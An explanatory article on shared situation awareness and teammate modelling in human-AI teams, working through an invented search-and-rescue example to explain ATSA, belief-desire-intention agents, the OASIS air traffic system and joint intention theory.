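# Shared situation awareness in human-AI teams: how teammates model one another's beliefs, desires, intentions, capabilities and status

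## What it means for human and AI teammates to be aware of one another

Two or more teammates have shared situation awareness when they have the same understanding of the parts of a situation they all need to know about. The idea comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines and with one another. Researchers first used it in aviation and military command, and now also apply it to teams that include an AI system, such as a robot, a drone, a driving system or a software agent. These teammates need to know about the building, road or document in front of them. They also need to know what the other member believes, wants, is about to do and can do, and what condition it is currently in. A teammate model is one member's representation of those things about another. Several researchers hold that a team cannot perform well without good teammate models.

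### A search of six rooms

In this invented example, a searcher and a tracked robot have to check six rooms for survivors. The rooms, numbered 1 to 6, lie along one corridor of a damaged building. The robot carries a thermal camera and a gas sensor, and it chooses for itself which room to enter next. Only the searcher can open a jammed door. The two exchange short messages by radio, and dust hides them from each other most of the time.

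Rooms 1 and 2 go well. While the searcher works in room 3, the robot drives ahead, finds the door of room 4 jammed and stops there to wait for her. She hears its motors go quiet and concludes that it has finished room 4 and moved on to room 5, out of earshot. So she starts shifting rubble by hand, a slow job she would have put off if she had known the robot needed her. The robot keeps waiting, although nothing has broken and both are doing their own jobs properly.

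Researchers have studied human-AI teams in search and rescue. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026), which classifies the teams that researchers have studied, lists search and rescue under disaster response and labels the team "ad hoc", meaning that it forms for the occasion.

### Situation awareness, alone and in a team

Situation awareness means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Mica Endsley gave this three-level definition in 1988, and *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review for the US military, also adopts it. The searcher correctly perceives that the motors are silent but misunderstands what the silence means. This makes her projection wrong too, and she expects rooms 4 and 5 to be finished by the time she leaves room 3.

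The crew of Eastern Airlines Flight 401, which crashed in the Florida Everglades in December 1972, made the same kind of mistake about a machine. Stout, Cannon-Bowers and Salas recount in *The Role of Shared Mental Models in Developing Team Situational Awareness* that the crew had become absorbed in a faulty indicator light for the landing gear and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged.

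Team situation awareness is the degree to which every member has the awareness their role requires. The National Academies conclude that information held somewhere in the team is no use if the member who needs it does not have it. The robot's map shows exactly where the robot is, but the searcher, who decides when to leave room 3, has no access to that map, so the team's awareness is poor.

Shared situation awareness is narrower, because teammates with different jobs do not need to know all the same things. Stout and colleagues describe a fighter aircraft with a pilot and a navigation officer. The pilot probably does not have to understand in detail how the radar works, but should know when the radar scope lacks a crucial piece of flight information and supply it. In the corridor, the human and the robot both need to know which rooms are clear, where the other is and who deals with the next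 door. The human does not need to know how well the robot's tracks grip the floor until it affects the plan.

A mental model is a more lasting knowledge structure that a person uses to describe, explain and predict a system, a task or another person. Andrews, Lilly and colleagues (2022), in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams*, distinguish the two by time. Mental models stay in long-term memory regardless of the situation, while situation awareness arises when someone applies them to the current one. Knowing that the robot stops at jammed doors is part of a mental model, while knowing that it is standing at door 4 is part of situation awareness. If the searcher had known the first, the silence would have suggested the second to her. Mental models can also be useful without being right. Andrews and colleagues repeat an old example of people who clear a pocket calculator many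 more times than necessary, which works even though they understand the device poorly.

Shared mental models are models of the task and the team that are similar enough across members for each to predict the others. The original proposal, as Andrews and colleagues summarise it, gave each member as many as four:

- a task model: how to clear a room, and what can go wrong
- an equipment model: how a thermal camera behaves in dust
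- a team model: what this particular teammate is like
- a team interaction model: who opens doors, and who reports what to whom

The searcher and the robot could agree completely on the first two and still end up where they did. They could also agree and both be wrong. If both work from the same outdated floor plan, they will predict each other well but make the same mistakes about the building.

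Predicting a teammate also takes a theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others and use these to predict their behaviour. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term when they asked what chimpanzees infer about others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because the inferences yield predictions. The searcher can hear the motors stop, but she has to infer what the robot will do next. The robot's inference is harder because it would have to represent a belief of hers that conflicts with its own map. Representing that belief would give the robot a reason to radio her, which it would lack if it assumed she knew everything it knows.

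Words such as "belief" and "awareness" have a limited meaning when applied to a machine. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, use "understands" for an AI agent only to refer to the representations it maintains and the actions it produces, without implying humanlike experience. The same reading applies to the robot. In research on language models, "situational awareness" often refers instead to a model's knowledge of itself and of being tested, as in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026).

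### What makes a machine a teammate

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, explain the difference between a tool and a teammate by comparing two machines that a pilot might trust with their life. The pilot sets an autopilot much as one picks a floor in a lift, but would probably balk at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman. The autopilot does a rigid job that the pilot can easily check, whereas the drone has to decide for itself when the pilot needs help.

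They derive five elements of a human-autonomy team from the literature on human teams: the machine has the authority to act on its own (agency), it communicates, it makes its intent known, human and machine share mental models, and each depends on the other for the result (interdependence). The search robot does well on agency, since it picks its own rooms, and on interdependence, since it needs her for doors and she needs it for gas readings. It has a radio for communication. It does badly on intent and shared mental models, at least at door 4.

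Using this list to ask whether teams need mutual awareness makes the answer yes by definition. Known intent and shared mental models are forms of mutual awareness, so a pair without them would not count as a team. The older definition in Stout and colleagues leaves the question open. Under it, a team is two or more people who interact dynamically, interdependently and adaptively toward a common goal, with assigned roles and a limited time together. They do not have to know much about each other. Only the word "people" excludes a robot, and the National Academies, which define teams by the need to coordinate interdependent members, do not require every member to be human. By that standard, the searcher and the robot are a team throughout, even when they fail each other.

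Researchers have not settled on either version. In *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023) used citations to map the recent literature and found no consistent definition of human-AI teaming. Many of the best-connected papers used words like "teaming" and "collaboration" with little or no explanation.

### The ATSA framework

Most earlier models of situation awareness treated the machine as one more thing for a person to be aware of. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, describe the human and the AI as having the same kind of awareness, and the team as having awareness too. Their framework has two individual cycles and a teaming cycle.

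The individual cycle adapts the psychologist Ulric Neisser's account of perception. A mental model produces expectations, which direct action, and action both gathers information about the world and changes it. The new information then corrects the model. For example, a robot whose map predicts an open doorway drives up to it, detects with its camera that the door is jammed, and updates the map. Gao and colleagues describe the same cycle for humans but treat the AI differently in two ways. Engineers can alter an AI's model and actions, even during operation, and an AI can give all its information equal priority, whereas human attention is limited.

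In the teaming cycle, "teaming understanding" replaces the mental model and "teaming control" replaces action. The team uses its understanding to make a plan that divides the functions between the members, and each member then acts on its share in a shared environment. The framework's transactive part, which lies between the individual cycles and the team's cycle, consists of the knowledge and action that pass between members. Gao and colleagues adapt it from distributed situation awareness, a theory that locates awareness in the whole system of people and devices.

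This explains the failure in the corridor fairly precisely. The robot's cycle runs correctly, and so does the searcher's, given the poor cues she has. But the information that the robot has stopped and needs help never passes through the transactive part, so she keeps following a plan in which the robot is in room 5.

Gao and colleagues divide the content of teaming understanding into a team part (who), a task part (what) and a communication part (how). The task part contains the current task and its conditions, the regularities that link conditions, actions and outcomes, and a shared prediction of what comes next. The communication part contains a shared vocabulary and the means and training to explain things to one another. They also describe the process of teaming understanding, using Endsley's three levels, and its state, meaning how high a priority each item has in a member's mind.

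Gao and colleagues illustrate a communication failure with a driver who watches a film while adaptive cruise control runs the car. The system detects a hazard and warns with lights and sounds, but the film already occupies the driver's eyes and ears. They say that the driver and the system agree on team and task but fail on communication. One could equally say that the system had no information about the driver's attention, which their scheme places under team. The parts overlap, and other authors divide them differently. Endsley (2023), in *Supporting Human-AI Teams*, divides what a human-AI team needs to share into awareness of the taskwork, the agent and the teamwork.

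*Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (2026) still uses the framework, as part of a broader account in which the human and AI are equal cognitive partners but the human makes the final decision.

### What to know about a teammate

The team part of the framework begins with agreements about how to work together, including how to revise those agreements. Gao and colleagues then make the strongest claim in this part, that awareness of oneself and of the others in the team is "an essential prerequisite for effective team performance". They cite two literature reviews for this, one by Andrews and colleagues and the other Sycara and Sukthankar's *Literature Review of Teamwork Models* (2006). Andrews and colleagues conclude that inconsistent terms and a lack of effective measures hold back the idea of human-AI shared mental models. The framework therefore assumes the claim, and support for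 it has to come from experiments on whether better models of teammates improve results.

Teammates should be aware of one another's beliefs, desires and intentions, which Gao and colleagues take from Rao and Georgeff's (1995) work on software agents. A belief is what an agent takes to be true, a desire is what it would like to bring about, and an intention is the course of action it has committed to. The framework places knowledge, characteristics, capabilities and status under belief, and divides capabilities and status each into cognitive, emotional and physical parts. Here is the whole list for the moment when the robot stands at door 4.

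| What to know | The searcher | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Rooms 1 and 2 are clear; she thinks the robot is in room 5 | Rooms 1 and 2 are clear; door 4 is jammed; the searcher is in room 3 |
| Characteristics | Thorough; finishes one room before leaving it | Stops at any jammed door without sending a message |
| Cognitive capability | Makes sense of unfamiliar damage; remembers only a few radio messages at a time | Stores an exact map; confuses faint voices with creaking beams |
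| Emotional capability | Can calm a trapped survivor | Can detect a raised voice; cannot comfort anyone |
| Physical capability | Opens jammed doors; cannot enter a room full of gas | Enters rooms full of gas; cannot open jammed doors |
| Cognitive resources (status) | Attention on the rubble, little left for the radio | Idle, all sensors free |
| Emotional state (status) | Nervous about the ceiling | None |
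| Physical availability (status) | Unhurt, arms tiring | Battery at 60 per cent, tracks undamaged |
| Desire | Find every survivor and get out safely | All six rooms cleared |
| Intention | Finish room 3, then go to room 6 | Wait for the searcher, then search room 4 |

The framework files capabilities and status under belief, which confuses what a teammate believes with what others believe about that teammate. The robot believes that door 4 is jammed, but its inability to open doors is a fact about the robot, and the searcher's belief about that fact may be true or false. It is clearer to treat beliefs, desires, intentions, capabilities and status as five separate things that a teammate model represents. The list was also originally written with people in mind. Its examples of physical availability are being drunk and being hurt, and the robot has no emotional state to enter.

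What teammates know about one another goes out of date at very different speeds. Capability, what a teammate is able to do, changes slowly, so a briefing beforehand could cover it. Status, a teammate's momentary condition, can change within minutes. Gao and colleagues count workload and intention among the fastest-changing items, so a report from five minutes ago may be worthless. Responsibilities used to be stable, but the National Academies point out that when human and machine can swap functions during a task, teammates have to keep track of who is responsible for what from moment to moment. Even capability may be unstable in agents built on large language models. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) observes that a model update, a changed system prompt or access to a new tool can make the same agent behave differently from one session to the next, sometimes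 without the user noticing.

Because the prerequisite covers self and others, the searcher and the robot each need a model of themselves and a model of the other, which makes four models in total. The robot's model of itself is accurate, and so is the searcher's model of herself, as far as we can tell from the story. Her model of the robot has the wrong location and intention. The robot's model of her has the right location but omits her belief that the robot had already gone, the one entry that would have prompted a message.

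## Belief, desire and intention as a model of an agent

Gao and colleagues drew on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design, which Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed at the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Melbourne. Rao and Georgeff meant it for programs that have to keep acting while the world changes, as in air traffic control. In *BDI Agents* (1995), they argue that such a program needs to store its beliefs, desires and intentions separately.

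### Why an agent needs all three

An agent needs beliefs because its sensors reach only part of the world at a time. An air traffic system, for example, gets wind readings from only some aircraft, at some places and times, so it has to store what it has learned about the wind field and update it after each reading. Rao and Georgeff call this stored information beliefs rather than knowledge because it only has to describe the likely state of the world. It may rest on assumptions that sometimes fail, such as that the sensors are accurate. Beliefs can be stored as a variable, a database, a set of logical sentences or a map like the search robot's.

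It needs desires, a record of its objectives and how much each one matters, because objectives can conflict. The same system may have orders to land one aircraft at 19:00, land another at 19:01 and maximize runway use, when it cannot do all three. Georgeff gave a second reason in a panel discussion, *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, by Georgeff, Pell and colleagues. Conventional software carries out each task without a record of its purpose, so it cannot recover when the task fails. People who miss a train can find another way because they remember their destination.

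It is less obvious why a program needs intentions, since it can already work out its best action from its beliefs and desires. But it must also handle changes that happen partway through. Under classical decision theory, it would start the calculation again, while an ordinary computer program would run the chosen procedure to the end. Suppose the robot needs 20 seconds to compare routes through the remaining rooms, but drifting dust and falling debris change its readings every 15 seconds. If it starts again at every change, it will never finish a calculation or move, but it may drive at a doorway that has just collapsed if it never recalculates.

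In Rao and Georgeff's model, the agent stores its chosen course of action, the intention, and reconsiders it only after a significant change. They assume that the agent can recognise such a change at once. It is much easier to notice that a doorway has collapsed than that a colleague has misunderstood something.

Georgeff backed this up with a simulated robot that collects points that appear, vanish and change value on a grid as it moves. A "cautious" version replanned at every change, and a "bold" version replanned only at crucial times. Software that never replanned did better than the cautious robot while the grid changed slowly, but its results got worse quickly as the changes sped up. Georgeff concluded that an agent should commit to its plans and reconsider them at crucial moments.

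The idea that intention is a state of its own comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who was writing about people. Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015) summarise his theory in *BDI Logics*. A desire may influence what someone does, whereas an intention controls it. Intentions also resist reconsideration and narrow down later choices. Someone who intends to speak in Amsterdam tomorrow and has decided to drive there no longer has a reason to check train timetables. Martha Pollack, another member of Georgeff and colleagues' panel, said Bratman started by asking why humans form plans at all. The answer was that plans let them concentrate on a few options when they cannot weigh them all.

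### One turn of the interpreter

A BDI agent runs a loop that reads and changes its beliefs, desires and intentions. It also has a queue of recent events and a library of plans. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition that must hold before the agent can use it, and a body that lists the steps. For example, the robot might have a plan triggered by a jammed door, which it can use only if a searcher is in the building. The steps would be to stop, wait for the door to open and search the room.

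After setting up its initial state, the agent repeats seven steps. Here is the turn in which the robot arrives at door 4.

| Step in the loop | What it does | The robot at door 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Option generator | Reads the event queue and returns the plans that fit | The camera has detected a jammed door; two plans fit, waiting for the searcher and going on to room 5 |
| Deliberate | Selects among the options | Selects waiting, because the designer gave priority to clearing rooms in order |
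| Update intentions | Adds the selection to the intentions | Adds "wait, then search room 4" |
| Execute | Performs one basic action, if one is due | Stops the motors |
| Get new external events | Adds whatever has happened in the meantime to the queue | Adds a scraping noise from room 3 |
| Drop successful attitudes | Removes desires and intentions that the agent has fulfilled | Removes "reach door 4" |
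| Drop impossible attitudes | Removes those it can no longer fulfil | Removes "drive straight into room 4"; keeps "search room 4", since the searcher can open the door |

The robot never considers using the radio, because its library has no plan for sending a message when a door is jammed. A designer could add one without changing the existing plans, which Rao and Georgeff count as a main advantage of the approach. In an air-combat simulation, replacing rules written in FORTRAN with plans cut the time needed to change tactics from two months to less than a day.

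The full theory is too slow to run because it requires the agent to work out every consequence of what it believes. Rao and Georgeff's working systems therefore store only simple facts about the present, not "either-or" or "if-then" statements. A robot that models a teammate this way can store that the searcher is in room 3, but it has no direct way to store that she is either in room 3 or already on her way to room 6.

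### Possible worlds and axioms

Rao and Georgeff also gave the three states a mathematical meaning, so that a designer can check in advance how an agent will behave. They start with a decision tree, in which the environment determines what happens at chance forks and the agent chooses at decision forks. They then split the tree at every chance fork into smaller trees, which are the possible worlds. Each one describes one way the world might be and contains only the agent's own choices.

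If the robot does not know whether room 4 contains a survivor, it has two belief-accessible worlds, one with a survivor and one without. In both, it can either wait or go on to room 5. An agent believes a statement at a given time exactly when the statement is true at that time in all its belief-accessible worlds. The door is jammed in both worlds, so the robot believes that it is jammed. The robot does not believe that the room is empty or that somebody is in it, because each is true in only one of the worlds.

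The desire-accessible worlds keep only the branches that lead to what the agent wants, in this case six cleared rooms. If going on to room 5 and coming back later would also clear all six, both branches stay. The intention-accessible worlds keep only the course the agent has chosen, which is to wait and then search room 4. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) links the three sets by requiring that every belief-accessible world contain a goal-accessible one, and every goal-accessible world an intention-accessible one. As a result, an agent can have a goal only if it believes the goal is possible, and can intend only what is among its goals.

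Belief follows a system that logicians call KD45, after its four axioms:

- K: an agent that believes one thing, and believes that it implies another, believes the other too.
- D: an agent never believes both a statement and its opposite.
- 4: an agent that believes something believes that it believes it.
- 5: an agent that does not believe something believes that it does not believe it.

Desires and intentions follow only K and D. D does not allow desires to conflict, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier point that they compete. The 1991 paper avoids the problem by using "goals", meaning mutually consistent desires that the agent has chosen.

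KD45 does not require beliefs to be true, so it suits teammates, who can be wrong. It allows, for example, the searcher's mistaken belief that the robot has cleared room 4. Axiom K is harder to accept for a person. Combined with the rule that an agent believes every logical truth, it implies that the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. Rao and Georgeff acknowledge this defect, which is usually called logical omniscience. If the robot modelled the searcher this way, it would credit her with conclusions she has had no time to draw.

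The logic handles side effects better. In Rao and Georgeff's example, a patient can intend to have a tooth filled, and believe that this always hurts, without intending the pain. Similarly, the robot should not conclude that the searcher wants to make noise just because she knows that moving rubble makes noise.

### When an agent drops an intention

The axioms above do not determine how long an agent keeps an intention. Rao and Georgeff define three kinds of commitment, which differ in what makes the agent drop the intention. Suppose that later in the search the robot hears what could be a faint voice in room 5 and forms an intention to find the person there. Its camera then shows that the room is empty and the sound came from a creaking beam. The last column of the table covers a different case, in which someone may well be in room 5, but the rescue commander has given that room to another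 team, so finding the person is no longer the robot's goal.

| Commitment | The agent keeps the intention until | Room 5 turns out to be empty | Another team takes over room 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | Keeps searching | Keeps searching |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes that success is possible | Leaves | Keeps searching |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer has the goal | Leaves | Leaves |

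Only a change of goals distinguishes the last two. The empty room case does not, because an agent cannot keep a goal it believes to be impossible. Mixed versions are also possible, and the one Rao and Georgeff find particularly interesting is an agent that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about the means.

Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blindly committed agent gives up an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so they can prove that it will eventually believe this, but the proof does not guarantee that the belief is true. The robot in the empty room, for example, would eventually believe that it had found somebody.

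Anyone who wants to predict a teammate needs to know which kind of commitment it has. Suppose the searcher learns by radio that the robot is waiting at door 4, and she needs another 12 minutes in room 3. If the robot is single-minded about waiting and still believes she can come, it will be there when she arrives. If its designer set a limit of five minutes, it will be in room 5, and her information about its intention will have been out of date for seven minutes. In both cases she was right about the intention but didn't know what would make the robot drop it.

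The same goes for the robot's model of the searcher. In Bratman's account, as Meyer and colleagues present it, people give up an intention when they have achieved it, when they believe they cannot, or when they abandon a larger intention that it served. The searcher is moving rubble to check the back of room 3. If she finds another way to see the back of the room, she will stop, and a robot that has stored only "moving rubble" could not predict that.

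### OASIS at Sydney airport

The main application in the 1995 paper is OASIS, a system that helped the Flow Director, a human controller at Sydney airport, put arriving aircraft in order. According to *The OASIS Air Traffic Management System* (Ljungberg and Lucas, 1992), as many as 60 aircraft an hour could land on two crossing runways in good weather, while some other runway combinations allowed only 12. The Flow Director estimated when each aircraft could land, set a landing order, and asked pilots to change speed, lengthen or shorten their route, or circle.

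OASIS gave every arriving aircraft its own software agent. Five more agents handled coordination, the landing sequence, wind, the separation between aircraft, and communication with the Flow Director. According to Rao and Georgeff, up to seventy or eighty agents ran at once. For an aircraft agent, each possible wind speed at a point on the route gives a separate belief-accessible world. Its branches are the paths the aircraft could fly within its speed and altitude limits. The desire-accessible worlds contain only the paths that arrive at the assigned time, and the intention-accessible worlds contain only those that are best for fuel and performance.

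The agent that arranged the landing sequence was single-minded, meaning that it kept its sequence until it believed that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one could not meet its time. If the wind changed but every aircraft could still land on schedule, the agent kept the sequence, whereas classical decision theory would have required a new calculation. This stability presumably also mattered to the people involved, since each new sequence could mean new instructions to pilots.

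The Flow Director made the final choice. In one of Ljungberg and Lucas's examples, an aircraft had to be delayed by six minutes, and the system offered to either slow it from 300 to 230 knots or have it circle for six minutes. Once the Flow Director had picked an option, the aircraft's agent adopted it as its plan and monitored progress.

By 1995 OASIS was running in trials alongside normal operations at Sydney airport, using live radar data. The trials are good evidence that BDI agents could keep up with a fast-changing task. They are weaker evidence that the agents improved the traffic, because Rao and Georgeff give no figures for delays or landing rates.

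### From building an agent to describing one

Gao and colleagues use the three states to describe a teammate, which requires further argument. Rao and Georgeff gave a designer reasons to put three stores into a machine, but they did not show that every competent teammate has such stores. They even allow that an engineer could specify a system in these terms and build it without a separate data structure for each state. Even if a teammate has such stores, they do not help an outsider who cannot see them. In OASIS, an agent's internal state was private, and another agent could learn its beliefs or intentions only by sending it a message to ask.

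Attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to people is easier to defend than attributing them to machines, because Bratman's theory was about people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes BDI agents as a way to model human thinking, which is closer to Bratman's theory than to the use of BDI in air traffic control. For machines, the usual defence is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which treats something as a rational agent with beliefs and desires because doing so predicts what it does. On this view, the attribution is justified only to the extent that it predicts well.

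Rao took the step early, with Graeme Murray of Australia's defence research organisation. In simulated air combat, a pilot's situation awareness depends on working out what other pilots believe, want and intend from how their aircraft move. *Multi-Agent Mental-State Recognition and its Application to Air-Combat Modelling* (Rao and Murray, 1994) has the interpreter use plans both to act and to recognise what others are doing. It assumes that the observer knows the other's plans correctly and completely, and has only a few of them to consider at any moment. The searcher lacks this complete knowledge, since she does not know about the robot's plan for jammed doors. Inferring mental states without such knowledge is a large subject of its own.

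To use what it has inferred, an agent needs a way to store one mental state inside another. Bosse, Memon and Treur (2007), in *Modelling Animal Behaviour Based on Interpretation of Another Animal's Behaviour*, do this with a BDI model at two levels. One agent reasons with its own beliefs, desires and intentions, and some of its beliefs are about those of another agent. In their notation, the robot at door 4 could store:

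`belief(robot, belief(searcher, clear(room4)))`

This reads "the robot believes that the searcher believes that room 4 is clear". The robot can store it alongside its own belief that room 4 is not clear without breaking axiom D, because only the second is the robot's belief about the room itself. Adding a third level, what the searcher believes about the robot's beliefs, takes only another pair of brackets.

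Bosse and colleagues give the example of a prey animal that tries to avoid being eaten. The predator desires to eat the prey if it believes the prey is alone, intends to kill it if it also believes the prey is weak, and acts if it believes the prey is slow. The prey has beliefs about this chain and reasons backwards from the attack it wants to prevent. The attack depends on the predator's beliefs, which depend on what the predator observes, so the prey calls other animals, behaves aggressively or runs fast.

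The same reasoning would work for the robot, with a friendlier purpose:

1. The robot wants the searcher to open door 4.
2. Whether she opens it depends on whether she intends to.
3. Her intention depends on whether she believes the door is jammed.
4. Her belief depends on whether she receives a message.
5. So the robot wants her to receive a message, and if the radio is free, it sends one.

With this model, the robot would not need a fixed rule to report every jammed door. It would report one only when the searcher did not already know about it. Bosse and colleagues tested their model in computer simulations, using rules they had written by hand. The simulations show that a program can do this kind of nested reasoning, but they are not evidence that animals do. Bosse and colleagues also point out that the standard model has no general account of where desires come from. A designer therefore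 has to give the robot a list of what searchers usually want.

An agent that has attributed beliefs to someone can predict what they will do either by applying a separate set of rules about how others think (theory-theory) or by running its own reasoning on their beliefs and goals (simulation). *Modeling agents with a theory of mind* (2009) implemented both in a case study and favoured simulation. Simulation is probably the better choice when both agents are similar programs. It is riskier in a mixed team, because a robot that ran its own planner on the searcher's beliefs would predict what a robot would do in her place, without accounting for any nervousness about the ceiling.

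Attributing mental states to one another can help software agents work as a team. In *Combining theory of mind and abductive reasoning in agent-oriented programming*, Montes, Luck and colleagues (2023) tested agents that reason from their teammates' point of view in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Reasoning this way raised the team's score, made its communication more efficient and reduced uncertainty.

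### Where capability and status belong

Rao and Georgeff faced critics on two sides. Decision theorists and planning researchers doubted that an agent needs all three states of belief, desire and intention, while sociologists and distributed AI researchers doubted that three are enough. In their 1995 paper, Rao and Georgeff answer only the first group, arguing for "the necessity (though not the adequacy)" of the three.

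The BDI model has no separate category for an agent's capabilities or status. Capabilities are implicit in the agent's plan library, so a robot that cannot open jammed doors simply has no plan for doing so. Its battery level is one more fact in its belief store. This is enough for running the robot, but it gives little help to a teammate who wants to know what the robot can do and what condition it is in.

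KARO, a later logic described by Meyer and colleagues, adds a separate operator for ability and distinguishes ability from opportunity, meaning that circumstances allow the action. In KARO, an agent "can" bring about a result only if it has both the ability and the opportunity, the action would produce the result, and the agent knows all this. At door 4, the robot lacks the ability. The searcher has the ability, and nothing prevents her from walking over, but she does not know that the door is jammed. So neither of them "can" open it, although all the team lacks is a message telling her about the jam.

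Status fits the model less well. Researchers have used KARO to define some emotions through goals and plans. Fear, for instance, arises when something threatens a state that the agent wants to maintain. This covers the searcher's worry about the ceiling, which threatens her goal of getting out safely. The tiredness in her arms does not follow from anything she believes, wants or intends, but it affects how fast she can clear rubble and whether she can force a door, so the robot needs to represent it separately.

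The basic model also includes no specific account of teams. The introduction to Georgeff and colleagues' panel lists this among the common criticisms of the model, along with its poor fit for agents that learn. Pollack replied that Bratman's theory only has to be compatible with an account of learning and social behaviour, and does not have to provide one. That seems fair to Bratman, but it means that explaining joint intentions requires an additional theory.

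### BDI and language models

Many current agents run on large language models, which produce plans as text without needing a BDI interpreter. Some researchers now combine the two approaches. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, which keeps the BDI reasoning cycle but lets people write plans in ordinary language. NatBDI selects a plan by using a language-inference model to check whether the agent's current beliefs imply the situation the plan is meant for. The searcher could then write a plan such as "if a door is jammed and I am in another room, call me". *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (2025) defines a formal vocabulary for mental states that language models and logic-based agents could share.

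A language model can already state a goal and a plan when someone asks for them, so the explicit structure has to add something more. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) gives the clearest account of what that is. Beliefs correspond to the agent's memory and its record of the world, and intentions to structured plans and queued calls to software tools. The language model may propose beliefs and draft plans, but a separate program decides by explicit rules what to adopt and when to revise it. Three parts do this work:

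- adoption filters, which decide when a possible goal becomes an intention, for example after a person has approved it
- execution monitors, which check whether the situation still supports the intention
- reconsideration policies, which set how often, and on what signals, the agent plans again

Suppose a language model on the robot proposes to leave room 4 and search room 5 first. The adoption filter could require the searcher's consent. The execution monitor could check the gas sensor, and the reconsideration policy could make the robot plan again after ten minutes or whenever a radio message arrives. The searcher would then have written rules for when the robot will drop its intention. With a language model alone, she would have to infer this from past behaviour or ask the model to predict what it will do.

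The structure does not make the beliefs true. If the language model summarises a noisy recording as "voice in room 5", the belief store will record a voice in room 5 whether or not there was one. The record is useful to a teammate only if it controls what the agent does. If the robot's motors take their commands from another part of the system, a searcher who reads "waiting at door 4" in the intention store may go there and find no robot.

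## Mutual belief, joint intentions and the duty to inform

The BDI model describes how one agent pursues its own intentions, so it must be extended to describe a team. The simplest extension, giving two agents the same intention and letting each know that the other has it, is not enough. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) shows why with an example of two drivers.

Driver A is leading driver B until B knows the way home. Both intend this, and each knows that the other does. If A turns out not to know where B lives, A has no reason to keep leading and can speed away. If B starts to recognise the streets, B can pull over to enjoy the scenery without telling A. Even if neither event happens, the arrangement can fail because each driver knows that either event could. When B stops with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and drive on. B might even keep driving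 with a failing engine for fear of giving A that impression.

The searcher made A's mistake in the corridor. The robot stopped, and she took this to mean that it had finished.

Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes similar failures among simulated attack helicopters, each flown by a separate program with hand-written instructions for coordinating with the rest. In demonstrations in 1995 and 1996, a commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position. A scout crashed into a hillside, and the others waited indefinitely for its report. Another pilot shot an enemy vehicle that the company was trying to avoid but did not tell anyone, so the company planned a detour it no longer needed. Tambe's group first tried adding an instruction for each failure, but new failures kept appearing as the missions became more complex.

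### Joint persistent goals

Levesque and colleagues start with the persistent goal of a single agent, which is close to Rao and Georgeff's single-minded commitment. The agent believes a statement p is false, wants it to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes p is true or never will be. It may also have a reason q for the goal, and can drop the goal if it stops believing q.

Replacing "believes" with "mutually believe" throughout is not enough to extend this definition to a pair, because one member can learn something the other does not know. If the robot alone finds out that p is impossible, it has to give up the goal, but the modified definition would require both members to keep the goal until they mutually believed that p was impossible. Letting members drop the goal as soon as they no longer agree would not work either, since any uncertainty about the other member would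 then dissolve the team.

The solution is a joint persistent goal. Two agents x and y have one, to achieve p for reason q, when three conditions hold:

- They mutually believe that p is currently false.
- They mutually believe that both of them want p to become true.
- Until they mutually believe that p is true, that p can never be true, or that q is false, they mutually believe that each of them has p as a *weak goal*.

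A weak goal allows for private discoveries. Suppose that only one person is missing in the building, and the searcher and the robot have a joint persistent goal to find that person. The robot has p as a weak goal if it is in any one of these states:

| What the robot believes | What it wants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They have not found the person | To find the person | It is still searching |
| They have found the person | Mutual belief that they have | Its camera shows the person in room 5 |
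| They can never find the person | Mutual belief that they cannot | The only unsearched room has collapsed completely |
| The reason for the search has gone | Mutual belief that it has gone | The commander tells it that the person walked out an hour ago |

The 1990 definition of a weak goal has only the first three states. The later version, in Smith and Cohen's *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, includes the fourth.

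Suppose the robot finds the person in room 5 while the searcher is still moving rubble in room 3. If the robot had only an individual goal, it could stop there. With the joint goal, it also stops wanting to find the person, and strictly speaking the joint goal ends at that moment. But the two do not yet mutually believe that they have found the person, so the last of the three conditions still applies. The robot therefore has to keep wanting this mutual belief until they have it. Levesque and colleagues prove this as a theorem, and the duty to inform follows from it. In practice, the robot will usually have to send a message.

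The searcher has a matching duty not to stop just because she suspects that the robot has found somebody. Levesque and colleagues think this is rational, though they admit it may seem counterintuitive. She knows that her partner will tell her if she is wasting her time, and if both gave up at the first suspicion, the search would fail. More generally, Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, say that members accept the overhead of acting jointly in return for sharing the work in a way that survives some failures and misunderstandings.

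The duty does not cover the jammed door, because when the robot stops at door 4, the goal of clearing all six rooms is still unachieved, possible and relevant, so the robot has discovered nothing that it must report. The theory handles this case with a *joint intention*, which is a joint persistent goal to carry out an action while mutually believing throughout that they are carrying it out. Levesque and colleagues expect people with a joint intention to signal when they start, to reassure each other along the way and, where they take turns, to make sure that the other knows whose turn it is. If the searcher and the robot jointly intend to clear room 4 by her opening the door and the robot then going in, the robot has to let her know that it is her turn.

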